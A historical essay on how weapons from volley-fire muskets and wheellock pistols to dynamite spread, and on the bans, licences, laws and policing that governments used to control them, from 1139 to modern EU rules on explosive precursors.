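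The method works only if frightened men keep their places while the rank in front appears to run away. On 19 August 1595, about 2,500 Dutch soldiers practised turning, dividing and re-forming in what Parker calls the first mass drill in Europe since Roman times, and from then on the army drilled daily. Its volleys broke the Spanish attack at Nieuwpoort in 1600, but the Dutch still had to retreat afterwards, and their leaders avoided land battles for decades. By the battle of Lützen, in Saxony, in 1632, nearly forty years after the letter, both sides were firing in ranks.

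More than 6,000 men died at Lützen in a few hours. Archaeologists have examined 47 skeletons from one mass grave there, and more of those men died from bullets than from blades. The Swedish king, Gustavus Adolphus, also died in the battle, after pistol shots to the back and head. He was wearing an elk-skin coat instead of armour because of an old bullet wound in his neck.

A gun took less training to use than a longbow. Volley fire brought back much of that training, but as group practice that somebody had to organise and pay for. This favoured whoever had a steady income, which was usually a government. Most rebels could seize guns but could rarely keep thousands of men together and drilling for years. Governments did not always have the advantage, however. The first people to use handguns on a large scale were the Hussites, religious rebels in Bohemia in the early fifteenth century, and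 the Dutch who introduced the new drill were also rebels, though they could fund it with taxes from rich towns.

### The military revolution debate

In a 1955 lecture, the historian Michael Roberts argued that Europe went through a "military revolution" between 1560 and 1660. In his account, new infantry tactics allowed much larger armies, which required more tax, and governments grew stronger by collecting it.

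Parker (1976), in *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660*, moved the start of the military revolution back to the early sixteenth century, and his 1988 book gave the bastion fort a central place in it. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Spanish Tercios*, attackers could no longer batter down a wall and walk in, so they had to surround a city for months. This took more men, and defenders enlarged their garrisons in turn. Parker also thinks these innovations, together with the gun-carrying sailing ship, help explain how Europeans came to claim a third of the world's land by 1775.

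Many critics dispute the dates of the revolution. Andrew Ayton thought the main innovations looked much less new from a medieval point of view, and Michael Mallett traced firearms, bastions and heavy infantry tactics in Italy to the fifteenth century. Jeremy Black placed the biggest changes either in the Middle Ages or after 1660. Parker answers that change came in short bursts separated by long quiet periods. This fits his dates for land warfare, in which larger armies followed the new forts in the 1540s and volley fire came in the 1590s. But a revolution spread over 160 years is hard to distinguish from ordinary development.

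Others object that Europe was not special. An Ottoman chronicle entry for 1595 describes the sultan's infantry firing in three ranks, and a Chinese manual of 1639 shows musketeers taking turns to fire, a method Chinese crossbowmen had used long before. Parker replies that only the Dutch version led to Lützen. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why armies so far apart used the same method. Slow loading was a problem everywhere, and taking turns is a fairly obvious solution once soldiers can practise together.

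Another objection to the claim that forts made armies grow is that forts may have forced attackers to raise bigger armies while letting defenders keep smaller ones. John Lynn found that France, short of money in the late seventeenth century, relied on a line of border fortresses to manage with fewer soldiers. The forts took only 17% of the budget. Siena similarly had part-time militiamen guard its forts, which left a small number of hired professionals free to fight.

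The link between the new warfare and rich states has better support. In *Technological Innovation and Search for Consensus*, Rabà studied the wars that the Habsburg and French kings fought over Italy between 1521 and 1559 and agreed with Parker. Siena's last war also fits this pattern. In April 1554 alone, the king of France sent 80,000 scudi to pay the soldiers defending the republic, more than Siena's treasury is known to have spent in any whole year.

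## Did bans and licences on crossbows and handguns work?

Bans and licences mostly failed to stop crossbows and handguns from spreading, though some probably affected where people carried them. While armourers and builders worked on defences, the Church and many rulers tried to restrict access to the weapons. Rulers had difficulty mainly because they wanted the same weapons for their own soldiers.

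### The Church's ban of 1139

In April 1139, nearly a thousand churchmen met in Rome for the Second Lateran Council and drew up thirty rules. Canon 29 condemned a "deadly and God-detested art" and forbade its use "against Christians and Catholics". The penalty was anathema, a formal expulsion from the Church. The quotations are from H. J. Schroeder's translation on Medieval Sourcebook's web page *The Canons of the Second Lateran Council, 1123*, whose title misdates the council.

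The Latin text of canon 29 covers both archers (*sagittarii*) and *ballistarii*, whom most historians take to be crossbowmen, although Schroeder translated the word as "slingers". The ban therefore applied to the bow as well as the crossbow, though popular histories often describe it as a crossbow ban. Because the bow took years to master, the Church was probably not objecting to how easily a novice could use a weapon. The ban did not apply to shooting at non-Christians.

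Schroeder thought canon 29 was aimed at shooting contests held for a wager, which an earlier pope had condemned in 1097. Marek, in *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, reads it as a rule about combat, which fits the words "against Christians" better. The same council ordered that farmers and merchants be safe at all times and forbade fighting from Wednesday evening to Monday morning. Marek concludes that the canon's main purpose was to limit war itself.

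The 1139 ban seems to have had little effect on armies. Theologians and lawyers held that it did not apply in a just war, and few rulers thought their own wars unjust. Richard I of England employed crossbowmen and died of a crossbow wound in 1199. Schroeder notes that tournaments, which the council also banned, became more popular and lasted until the sixteenth century. Nobody counted crossbows before and after 1139, so some lords may have used them less for a time. But the Church could punish offenders only by expelling them, and it did not try to limit who could make or own the weapons.

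In Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced on him in 1215, King John promised to send home the foreign knights and crossbowmen who had come to England with horses and arms. The charter is sometimes cited as another early restriction on crossbows, but it put no limit on the weapon itself. The barons wanted the men gone because John could use them against the barons. The pope annulled the charter about ten weeks later, and John hired more foreign troops for the civil war that followed.

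### A gun that fits under a cloak

The burning cord of a matchlock gave away the man who carried it. On a wheellock, pulling the trigger instead released a spring that spun a steel wheel against a piece of pyrite, and the sparks lit the powder. A person could load the gun at home, hide it under a cloak and fire it at once.

Gunmakers in Friuli, north-east of Venice, probably made the first wheellocks around 1500, according to Brooker (2007). The Venetian captain Da Porto described how his cavalry used such guns in 1509 or 1510. The enemy horsemen saw no lit matches and expected an attack with swords, so gunfire at close range threw them into confusion. The wheellock was simpler to use than a matchlock, but it cost more and was less reliable. Governments worried mainly that, without a lit match, people would have no warning of an attack.

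Governments reacted quickly to handguns. The first bans came less than twenty years after the first wheellocks, whereas armour took more than 250 years to adapt fully to the crossbow. The historian Catherine Fletcher, in *The long history of debates about gun control*, dates Europe's first restriction specifically on handguns to 1517, in the Austrian province of Styria. The Habsburgs banned wheellocks across their lands in 1518, and the Italian city-state of Ferrara followed in 1522. Sicily had banned small wheellocks by 1530 and Milan had banned wheellocks by 1538, according to *The Gun Debate Hasn't Changed in 500 Years*, Reason's review of Fletcher's 2026 book. But these bans were much harder to enforce than to issue.

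Styria also needed the guns it had restricted. Hungarian and Turkish raiders crossed its frontier, and its 2,000 to 4,000 professional soldiers wanted a weapon they could keep ready to fire (*What Can be Learned from the Landeszeugh*, 2007). In the same year as the wider ban, delegates from the Austrian lands spent months at Innsbruck negotiating an agreement on armament, which Fahlenbock discusses in *Das „Libell der Rüstung halben“*. In the seventeenth century, gunsmiths on one Austrian count's estate were still sending large deliveries of pistols and carbines to the armoury at Graz, the Styrian capital, according to Universalmuseum Joanneum's *Ferlach wheel-lock pistol, around 1640*.

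### Fines and informers in Bohemia

The kingdom of Bohemia tried to keep all guns off the streets, whatever their mechanism or length. It had forbidden hunting with handguns in 1500 and ruled against them again in 1510, so whether Styria was first depends on what counts as a restriction. In 1514 it ordered townspeople to leave their guns at home. None of this seems to have worked, according to *Between Menace and Utility* (Nicholson, 2010). In 1524 the kingdom issued a much fuller ordinance of twenty-two articles, which lords, knights and townsmen had each sent fourteen men to draft. Its preamble called the handgun unchristian and unmanly, "more for evil than for good".

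A lord, knight or townsman who carried a gun in public faced a fine of 6,000 groschen, when a horse cost about 100. Anyone who could not pay went to prison for six months. The fine went to whoever reported the offence, which gave everyone a reason to watch for guns. If informers raised a carrier's chance of being caught from one in a hundred to one in ten, his expected loss would rise from 60 groschen, less than the price of a horse, to 600.

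The ordinance punished peasants through their lords. A lord who had let his man carry a gun paid 600 groschen, and one who refused to deal with the case paid 3,000, so cooperating was cheaper. Anyone who shot at another person faced death. Hungary was harsher towards peasants. After their uprising of 1514, a peasant who carried a gun could lose his right hand.

But the Bohemian law also let lords, knights and townsmen keep guns at home for defence and, with a sealed letter of permission, take them out to chase criminals. In 1559 a Prague court prosecuted a deputy bailiff for firing a gun in public, so officials enforced the rules at least occasionally. Nicholson gives no crime figures from before and after 1524, so we can't tell whether the fines reduced shootings.

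### Forty years of decrees in Bologna

More evidence survives from Bologna, a city under papal rule. *'The Rascal with his fire stick'* (Tryner, 2024) traces the city's gun laws and court cases through the sixteenth century. Bologna banned small handguns in 1522 and seems to have added the arquebus two years later. By 1530, carrying a prohibited weapon in daytime brought a fine of five gold ducats, or ten for a gun, and three pulls of the cord, a torture in which officers hoisted the offender on a rope.

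The 1530 decree also cancelled every existing licence, including those that officials had granted by word of mouth. It exempted travellers leaving the city, soldiers on the city's payroll, and certain officials and notables with their families. The historian Francesco Guicciardini, who became governor in 1531, repeated the ban and cancelled all licences at least three times in his first few years. In 1544 the city told holders of unofficial licences to report whoever had issued them, and in 1552 it cancelled all licences again.

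Some gun owners responded to the bans by switching to other small guns. Bologna had singled out short wheellocks by 1550. In 1555 it had to close a loophole for small matchlocks, and in a 1561 decree it complained that people had found other small guns to hide. But the government did not want the countryside unarmed, and in 1614 it ordered peasants to keep at least one loaded gun at home against bandits and unruly nobles.

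Many people probably ignored the rules, as Reason, a libertarian magazine hostile to gun control, infers from the repeated decrees. But repetition alone is weak evidence, because a new governor could reissue a ban to assert his authority, and the city also issued special bans for carnival or while the Church was choosing a new pope. Tryner suggests that Guicciardini may have cancelled licences partly to build his own network by granting new ones.

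Crime records are more useful, though they also have gaps. In a register covering 120 years of executions in Bologna, 32 of 791 cases (about 4%) mention a gun, and such mentions become more frequent from the mid-sixteenth century. The historian Colin Rose found guns in 39% of a sample of 51 seventeenth-century homicides. These figures suggest that guns became a common murder weapon despite decades of bans, but the first is a share of executions and the second a share of homicides, so they don't show a tenfold rise.

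Many offenders never had to fire their guns. Threatening someone at close range took no practice, and it was more common than shooting in the cases Tryner studied. In 1561, in the small town of Castel Bolognese, Sancto Palantieri attacked a man in the marketplace and walked up to the town gate with a wheellock arquebus. Three guards with polearms let him out. One of them told the court that he would have kept the gate shut against a man with any other weapon, though another guard was Palantieri's relative and may have influenced the decision.

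The laws had some effect. Tryner thinks people were less likely to carry guns casually inside Bologna, where the penalties were higher, than in the countryside. Officers checked the length of guns, and in 1566 they released one man because his wheellock was long enough to be legal and tortured another whose gun was too short. Some owners sought permission. VoegelinView's *To Arms* describes a licence that allowed a cowherd named Vincenzo to carry a gun for hunting but not in crowded places, where it might go off. Such rules could reduce accidents and sudden quarrels among people willing to obey them, but they were much less likely to stop a planned murder.

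### Why states protected the gunmakers

In *The Firearm Revolution*, Fletcher (2026) argues that the controls were weak because governments needed armed subjects and a working gun industry. In this account, one decision led to another, starting in the early sixteenth century, when Italian states set up militias and taught local men to shoot. Guns then spread to farmers, who used them against foxes and other pests, and to bandits. Travellers asked to carry guns for protection from bandits, and officials granted more exemptions. By the time writers began to question whether guns were much use in self-defence, people were used to owning them and many workers depended on making them.

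The states encouraged this familiarity by holding shooting competitions so that citizens would practise, as Fletcher describes in *Introducing “Firearms and the State in Sixteenth-Century Italy”*. According to Leiden Medievalists Blog's *A good guy with a sword*, German rulers faced the same choice, and the benefits of an armed population seemed to outweigh the danger even after uprisings.

Governments also restricted users and left makers mostly alone. Apart from a brief attempt by the Papal States to ban manufacture, the rules of the 1530s and 1540s applied to people who carried or used guns. Fletcher explains, in an article quoted in Inkstick Media's *Drilling Down*, that "the geopolitical situation favoured the maintenance of an industry" that could supply more weapons quickly. A state that closed its workshops in peacetime would have had to buy weapons from a neighbour, possibly an enemy,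 when war came.

The main gun workshops were in Gardone and the surrounding valley, north of Brescia, under Venetian rule. *Agents of Firearms Supply in Sixteenth-century Italy* (Fletcher 2022) argues that the gunmakers' importance to Venice gave them bargaining power. A Venetian official estimated in 1562 that the valley had forty forges and exported 25,000 guns a year. Ten years later, during a war with the Ottomans, another official counted 200 forges making 300 guns a day, or close to 100,000 a year. Venice could not keep all these workers employed between wars without letting them sell abroad.

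Venice tried to control where the guns went. Buyers needed export licences, and some had to leave a deposit until officials confirmed that the whole shipment had arrived. But in 1531 Venice ordered the arrest of two former gate constables for letting smugglers take guns out of Brescia. Private merchants also bought up stock, apparently outside the licensing system. Skilled gunmakers left too. In 1548 Venice threatened to confiscate the property of those who had gone to Florence, yet by 1551 the Duke of Florence had hired one Brescian to supply 900 arquebuses and 100 muskets a year.

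Venice had trouble controlling guns even in the valley itself, because it could not easily disarm people whose work it depended on. In 1553 its official Cattarino Zen complained that everyone there carried an arquebus and that "even the women carry two", both wheellocks. He may well have exaggerated, since he was angry with a community he considered heretical.

Some people favoured wide gun ownership, including a Venetian official who believed it had reduced homicides around Brescia. An anonymous treatise, probably from the 1570s, disputed that guns were useful in self-defence. In the eighteenth century the Milanese writer Cesare Beccaria argued that gun laws disarmed victims and helped their attackers. His argument is strongest where criminals can easily get a banned weapon, as they could in Italy. It is weaker against rules for markets and churches, where a gun could kill by accident or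 turn a quarrel into a shooting. According to New Books Network's *Catherine Fletcher, "The Firearm Revolution"*, Fletcher concludes that civic defence eventually mattered more to the Italian states than social order did.

### England's income test

An English act of 1541 barred people with an income below £100 a year from having or using crossbows and handguns. This excluded about 98% of the population, according to Schwoerer's *Gun Culture in Early Modern England*. Offenders risked forfeiture or a £10 penalty, according to the Firearms Research Center's summary in *33 Hen. 8, ch. 6 (1541)*. That penalty equalled 300 days' pay at eight pence a day, the ordinary wage a generation later.

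Even people who passed the income test could not have a handgun shorter than a yard or a hagbut (arquebus) shorter than three-quarters of a yard. Parliament blamed guns for murders, robberies and riots. It also wanted to protect archery, and in the same session it passed another act requiring men to practise with the longbow. The wish to protect archery helps explain why the ban covered the crossbow, which hardly anyone in England still saw as a new threat.

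The government relaxed the bans where an enemy might invade, even though a gun there was just as easy to use in a robbery. People who lived within twelve miles of the Scottish border could keep the forbidden weapons, and those near the coast or in the countryside also received concessions.

In 1548 a further act required people entitled to shoot to register their names with the local justices. In principle, an official could then check a gun owner's name against a list without investigating his income. The same act banned "hail shot", loads of small pellets that made up for poor aim.

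Many people ignored these rules. Schwoerer found reactions that ranged from grudging acceptance to wilful disobedience. The coroners' inquests that Gunn and Gromelski studied also suggest disobedience, because yeomen were the most common gun users in them and few yeomen had the required £100 a year. Hunters in the inquests also often loaded small pellets. Some of these people may have qualified for an exemption, and the inquests don't show how many others obeyed and went without a gun. The Crown also undermined its own law from 1573 by training selected militiamen to use firearms. Most of them would have been too poor to pass the income test.

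### The killing of William of Orange

William of Orange, who led the Dutch revolt against Philip II of Spain, had good reason to expect an assassin after the king put a price on his head in 1580. Two years later a merchant's clerk shot him with a pistol in Antwerp, and he barely survived. On 10 July 1584 Balthasar Gérard shot him dead at close range inside William's house in Delft.

Gérard had gained access to William by pretending to be a persecuted Protestant and carrying messages for his side. According to the usual account, he bought his pistols from a soldier of William's guard with money William had given him. Tryner, citing the historian Lisa Jardine, calls William's killing the first assassination of a head of state with a gun. That depends on whether a regent counts as a head of state, since a gunman had killed the Earl of Moray, the regent of Scotland, in 1570.

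A ban on small pistols would probably not have saved William. The Italian bans commonly exempted bodyguards, and in Delft a guard seems to have supplied the assassin, Gérard. The threat of punishment did not deter Gérard either. He was prepared to die, and Philip had promised a large reward. The Dutch executed him with great cruelty four days after the killing. The guards could have stopped him only by keeping him away from William or searching him.

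Gérard did not need to be a good shot because he fired from a few steps away. A knife might have been enough at that distance, since assassins stabbed Henry III of France to death in 1589 and Henry IV in 1610. The pistol made the attack easier to carry out and harder to block, but Gérard's false identity probably helped him more.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Japan is the most famous claimed success. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers for the country's warring lords. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who by then controlled most of the country, ordered farmers to hand over their swords, bows, spears and guns. He said the metal would go into a great Buddha. The order also made it harder for farmers to rebel or refuse taxes.

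Noel Perrin's 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun* popularised the story of Japan's turn away from firearms. In his account, the Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers from 1603, gathered the gunmakers in a few places, made them get official approval for orders, and then bought fewer and fewer guns. Perrin thought Japan could do this because it was hard to invade, and because its large warrior class valued the sword and disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman. He wrote during the nuclear arms race and offered Japan as proof that a country could turn back from a military technology.

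Historians of Japan have criticised this account because the country gave up large-scale gun warfare but kept using guns. The shoguns and lords kept arsenals, and rebels used firearms against the shogun's army at Shimabara in 1637 and 1638. The historian David Howell has shown that guns were common in villages for the next two centuries. Farmers used them to drive off boar and deer, and officials registered them and treated them much like farm tools.

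Peace explains much of the change. After Shimabara there were no major wars for over two hundred years, so the government would have bought fewer guns even without restrictions. Villagers kept their guns, contrary to Perrin's account of disarmament, but seldom used them against officials, even during protests. Registration may have helped bring about this success for social order.

### What made control possible?

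| Case | Enforcement | Makers | State's own demand | Outside threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canon 29 | Expulsion from the Church | Many, in many countries | High | High |
| Italian wheellock bans | Fines, torture, licences | Many small workshops, with a centre at Gardone | High for guns in general, lower for small wheellocks | High |
| England's acts | Fines, forfeiture, registration | A growing industry, at first in London | Rising | High on the border and coast |
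| Tokugawa Japan | Registration and official approval of orders | Few official centres | Low after the wars ended | Low until the 1850s |

Once Japan had a single government, its gunmakers had no competing ruler nearby to hire them. Gardone dominated Italian gunmaking, but its gunmakers could move to Florence and its customers included rival states. The concentration of gunmaking therefore can't alone explain why Japan did better. Severe penalties can't explain it either, because Italian and Bohemian penalties were severe too.

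Japan also had little need for new guns and faced little danger of invasion. Because all these conditions held at once, we cannot tell from this one case which mattered most. The Italian evidence suggests that rivalry between states was a serious obstacle to restricting guns, since any ruler who limited production alone would have weakened himself. Fletcher notes that some sixteenth-century political thinkers drew the same conclusion and argued that the spread of guns needed an international solution. Japan's long period of low outside threat ended when American warships arrived in 1853. The shogun and the lords hurried to buy and make modern guns, and by 1868 they were using them against each other in a civil war.

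## What did governments do when small groups could buy dynamite?

Governments regulated the sale of dynamite, made it a crime to hold explosives without a good reason, and built police forces to watch the people they thought would use them in attacks. They never took dynamite off the market. They wanted it for mines and railways, just as the rulers who failed to ban handguns had wanted guns for their armies. Bombings still faded in some countries before 1914 while continuing in others, so access to dynamite can't fully explain the pattern.

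### What a buyer still had to know

The Swedish inventor Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. It was much more powerful than gunpowder and, unlike liquid nitroglycerine, stable enough for ordinary workers to carry and store. According to Cronin (2020), in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, the public could buy explosives at a hardware store or by post, and dynamite cost 36 cents a pound in Oregon. A small group no longer needed a chemist or an army's stores to get an explosive that could wreck a building.

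Dynamite reduced the skill needed to obtain explosives more than the skill needed for the rest of an attack. A bomber still had to make a device that went off at the right time, and many failed. In February 1884, a bomb at London's Charing Cross station failed to explode because its trigger misfired, according to The Conversation's *The first bomb disposal expert*. That December, men attaching a charge to London Bridge from a boat blew themselves up. Anarchist explosives killed 52 to 62 people in the United States between 1914 and 1920, including eight bombers, according to *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s* (Jensen, 2009).

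### The Fenian campaign

The Fenians, Irish republicans with strong support among emigrants in America, bombed British cities from January 1881 to January 1885. They had reason to think bombing might work. In 1867 a Fenian group trying to free a prisoner from Clerkenwell Prison in London used too much gunpowder and killed twelve people. The prime minister, William Gladstone, later said publicly that the explosion had convinced him to address Irish grievances. Kenna's *‘One skilled scientist is worth an army’* takes its title from a declaration by the Fenian congressman John Finerty, but the movement's founder, James Stephens, thought the idea of a bombing campaign wicked.

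Some Fenians made their own explosives. They ran a school in Brooklyn under "Professor Mezzeroff", an Irishman presented as a Russian expert, and at least four of his students went on to operate in Britain and Ireland. So the campaign did not depend entirely on explosives its members could buy, but some members still needed training.

On 24 January 1885, bombs exploded almost simultaneously in the Tower of London, Westminster Hall and the chamber of the House of Commons. The bombing campaign frightened the public but killed a handful of people, fewer than the single gunpowder explosion at Clerkenwell. Police arrested twenty men for the bombings, and Ireland remained under British rule.

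### How many people did the anarchists kill?

Anarchists wanted to abolish the state, and a minority believed in "propaganda by the deed", violence meant to inspire others to revolt. Jensen's estimates cover attacks with bombs, guns and daggers.

| Place and period | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| All countries except Russia, 1880–1914 | at least 160 | about 500 |
| After 1914, leaving out Russia and the worst years in Spain | at least 93 | about 375 |
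| Barcelona, 1919–1923 | about 350 of more than 700 murdered by rival gangs | no estimate |
| Russia, 1906–1907 | at least 2,000 of 4,000 political murders | no estimate |

Outside Russia, anarchists killed fewer than five people a year on average before 1914. Jensen's figure for Russia, taken from the historian Anna Geifman, is from a time of near civil war, when the state had partly collapsed. Cronin writes that the wave killed or injured thousands of civilians. It is hard to reach that total from Jensen's figures without including Russia, although Cronin is also writing about other kinds of attackers.

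Bombs caused only some of these deaths. Anarchists or former anarchists killed seven monarchs and heads of state or government between 1894 and 1912, more than any other terrorist group in history. On the usual list of the seven, every killer used a gun or a blade. Russian revolutionaries who were not anarchists killed the most famous bomb victim, Tsar Alexander II, in 1881.

Fear grew much faster than the death toll. Newspapers reported unrelated attacks as parts of a single worldwide plot, and people called almost anyone who threw a bomb an anarchist, including Indian nationalists with little interest in anarchism. Kaiser Wilhelm stayed away from Egypt in 1898 because he feared the Italian anarchists living there.

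### From safety rules to a law passed in one night

Britain already had rules on explosives when the Fenian campaign began. The *Explosives Act 1875*, in force from January 1876, regulated how people made and sold dynamite, gunpowder and other explosives. Colonel Vivian Majendie, the government's inspector of explosives, advised on its wording. The home secretary, Sir William Harcourt, later told the Commons that miners should need certificates and should draw dynamite each day from the mine owner's store instead of keeping it at home (Hansard, the official record of Parliament).

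Such rules could reduce accidents and make theft harder, but they did much less against people who brought explosives from abroad or made their own. Majendie concluded from the parts of the 1884 station bombs that the bombs came from America.

On 5 April 1883, Harcourt told the Commons that police in London had arrested a man early that day with nearly 90 kg of what they believed to be nitroglycerine. The following Monday, the government took a new bill through both Houses in one night. According to The Spectator's *News of the Week*, "no Irish Member opened his mouth" in the Commons.

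The UK's *Explosive Substances Act 1883* set a maximum sentence of life for causing a dangerous explosion, even if it hurt no one, and twenty years for preparing one. A person who held explosives in suspicious circumstances faced up to fourteen years unless he could show a lawful purpose. Magistrates could also question witnesses under oath before anyone had been charged, and the witnesses had to answer even if the answers might incriminate them.

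In the Lords, the opposition leader, Lord Salisbury, agreed that action was urgent but objected to making a permanent law in a panic. He pointed out that the definition of explosives covered ordinary ingredients such as alcohol, sawdust and photographers' chemicals. The Lord Chancellor replied that the danger was permanent because the substances would always exist. He said innocent owners were protected because there had to be reasonable suspicion and the Attorney General had to approve every prosecution (Hansard).

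Both men were partly right. The Act made it much easier than the older trade rules had for police to arrest a bomber before the bomb went off, and it is still in force, long after the conspiracy that prompted it. But it did not end the bombing campaign, whose worst day came 21 months after the Act.

### Political police and two treaties

In 1883 London's Metropolitan Police set up a unit, later called the Special Branch, to investigate the Fenians. The next year a bomb damaged its offices and destroyed some of its records. In the 1890s the unit began investigating anarchists. Jensen credits it with preventing several bombings, and no anarchist attacked a monarch or statesman on British soil in that decade.

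Other governments passed laws against anarchism itself. At least thirteen countries did so in the 1890s and 1900s, with penalties for encouraging anarchist crimes or belonging to an anarchist group. The United States barred anarchist immigrants in 1903.

In September 1898 an Italian anarchist killed Empress Elisabeth of Austria in Switzerland. Two months later the governments of Europe met in Rome for the first international conference on terrorism. The French ambassador thought its final agreement worthless, and several of its recommendations did come to nothing. Its more useful results were practical:

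- Police chiefs met twice in secret and agreed to exchange more information.
- More countries adopted a clause that let them extradite the killer of a head of state, who might otherwise have escaped as a political offender.
- More police forces learned the *portrait parlé*, a French system for describing a suspect's face by its fixed features. A French delegate said that it took thirty two-hour lessons.

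Sir Howard Vincent, a British delegate who arranged the secret meetings, claimed that the conference prevented anarchist attacks for a year and a half. An anarchist shot King Umberto of Italy in July 1900, about nineteen months after the conference closed.

The killing of US President McKinley in 1901 led governments to try again to cooperate against anarchists. Ten of them signed a secret protocol in St Petersburg in March 1904. They agreed on procedures for expelling anarchists, and agreed that each country would create a central office for the work and that police forces could write to each other directly. Britain, France, Italy and the United States did not sign. The United States had no national police force that could have carried out its obligations, and Italy feared that other countries would send thousands of anarchists back. Jensen found no specific attack that either agreement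 demonstrably stopped, but thinks they helped improve police intelligence generally.

The United States first licensed explosives nationally in October 1917, six months after entering the First World War, when the Federal Explosives Act required a licence to make, sell, buy or hold them. Congress wrote the Act for wartime, and permanent federal licensing came only in 1970. The deadliest anarchist bomb anywhere killed 33 people on Wall Street in September 1920, nearly two years after the fighting ended.

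### What the surveillance cost

Secret policing sometimes produced the violence it was supposed to prevent. In 1902 a former informer named Rubino fired at King Leopold of Belgium with a revolver he had bought with Italian police money. In Barcelona, Joan Rull took payment to help find bombs and planted them himself. In 1911 the Russian police gave a double agent, Dmitrii Bogrov, a ticket to the Kiev opera, where he shot the prime minister, Pyotr Stolypin.

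Governments also used the threat to act against people who had no part in it. The German chancellor Bismarck and the Italian prime minister Crispi exploited fear of anarchists to pass laws that they then used against socialist parties, which did not support terrorism. Italy held anarchists without convicting them, and Spanish police tortured prisoners. In the United States, the attacks helped bring about the FBI's surveillance powers, according to an essay on AI by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

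Some of these measures did not even make people safer. After a bomb hit a religious procession in Barcelona in 1896, the authorities tortured suspects in Montjuich prison, and in 1897 an Italian anarchist shot the Spanish prime minister in revenge. *The Pre-1914 Anarchist Lone Wolf Terrorist and Governmental Responses* (Jensen, 2014) compares four cases and finds that Spain's ruthless measures provoked violent revenge.

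### Why dynamite and not something else?

In her book *Power to the People*, the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin tries to explain which technologies spread to violent groups. She distinguishes between closed and open technologies. Governments can keep closed technologies, such as nuclear weapons, to themselves because they are expensive and hard to build, while the public can buy open ones, alter them and put them to new uses. According to a review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, she associates this spread with technologies that are accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to move and conceal, and no longer at the cutting edge.

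Governments hesitated to restrict dynamite, even after accidents and attacks, because railways and mines relied on it. Nobel tried to control it with patents and his own factories, but imitators produced as many as 125 varieties. Armies had little use for dynamite because it was unsuitable for artillery, so terrorists learned to exploit it before soldiers did. The Kalashnikov rifle, Cronin's other main example, began as a closed technology that the Soviet Union kept secret, and it spread worldwide only after Moscow began sharing it with allies.

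In *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), the reviewer Deborah Avant objects that almost all of these features also make a technology useful to everyone else, so a regulator can't use them to decide what to restrict. She also thinks Cronin gives too little attention to violence by states. Cronin replies that states were not her subject and that her book does describe their abuses.

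Cronin bases her theory on two weapons that spread widely, which makes it easy to mistake their common features for causes. She partly addresses this problem by examining explosives that terrorists did not take up, such as guncotton and gelignite. But even a good account of why dynamite spread would not explain who used it for murder. Randall Law, who introduces the discussion, notes that the four-wave history of terrorism Cronin borrows leaves out the largest terrorist campaign of the nineteenth century, by the Ku Klux Klan and other white supremacists in the United States. That campaign did not depend on dynamite. Jensen puts more weight on local traditions of violence and on economic and political distress than on anarchist ideas.

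### Why did the attacks stop?

The most useful comparison is between Italy and Spain, which both suffered serious anarchist violence in the 1890s. After 1900 the violence almost disappeared from Italian politics until the First World War, but in Spain anarchists tried to kill the king in 1905, 1906 and 1913 and murdered a prime minister in 1912.

Special laws and treaties don't explain the difference. Spain passed anti-anarchist laws, created special police squads and joined the 1904 protocol. Italy stayed out of the protocol, and Giovanni Giolitti, its leading politician at the time, refused to pass new laws against anarchists. He also tolerated unions and strikes, which gave discontented workers something else to join. When a man shot at the king in 1912, Giolitti avoided the word "anarchist" and kept most newspapers from printing the attacker's picture. He wanted the public to see a disturbed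 criminal instead of a martyr.

Policing probably helped too. After Umberto's death, Italy sent officers to recruit informers among emigrants from New York to Buenos Aires. In 1906 police found three bombs near a railway line the king was about to travel on. Because reform and better intelligence arrived together, we can't say how much each contributed. Britain also had both, with Europe's best detectives and the world's largest organised labour movement. Jensen concludes that political and social change mattered most, careful police work helped, and heavy-handed repression made matters worse.

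The First World War explains only part of the decline in anarchist violence. The violence had already declined in Italy and France before 1914, and there were new attacks after the war, including a bomb that killed 21 people in a Milan theatre in 1921. The Bolshevik revolution took away much of the anarchists' publicity. Prosperity returned in some countries from the mid-1920s, and dictators in Russia, Italy and Spain crushed the movement by force. None of these changes depended on dynamite becoming harder to buy.

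### Controlling ingredients and controlling instructions

Modern governments have returned to the problem Salisbury raised, that many ingredients of home-made explosives have ordinary uses. A 2013 European Union regulation restricted sales to the public of certain chemicals above set concentrations and required sellers to report suspicious purchases, large thefts and disappearances. Each country could ban the restricted sales, require a licence or, for some chemicals, require only a record of the sale.

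The European Commission reported in 2017 that these rules had helped to reduce the threat, with fewer of the chemicals on the market and more reports from sellers. This is weak evidence that the rules reduced attacks, because the Commission was judging its own policy and had no comparable region without the rules. Attackers in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016 still used home-made explosives. A stricter regulation, in force since February 2021, removed the option of only recording sales and put duties on online marketplaces.

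These controls can stop an impulsive or careless buyer, and they give a shop assistant a reason to call the police. They are weaker against someone who steals the material, buys it through a business or switches to another weapon. They also burden gardeners, cleaners and hobbyists, though much less than a complete ban would.

Instructions are harder to restrict because copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the owner with the original. By the 1870s, cheap scientific journals were already helping Americans make explosives at home, according to Kenna. The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The bill's first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any information on the internet about bomb-making materials or processes. Read literally, the draft could have covered a chemistry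 lesson or a mining manual.

Congress asked the Justice Department to study bomb-making instructions, and the department's 1997 report found that anyone could already get them from libraries and bookshops. The law Congress passed in 1999 applies only to people who teach bomb-making or distribute instructions with the intent that someone use them in a federal crime of violence, or who give them to a particular person knowing that he plans such a crime. Prosecutors can therefore punish someone who coaches a bomber, but they usually can't use the law against someone who posts a manual publicly if they can't prove intent. Convicting the author also would not remove the copies.

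Under Britain's Terrorism Act 2000, a person can commit an offence merely by possessing a document likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless he has a reasonable excuse. The Act therefore covers readers whom the American law does not, but a researcher or a curious teenager may have to explain a download to the police.

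## How did software makers respond to attackers who used other people's tools?

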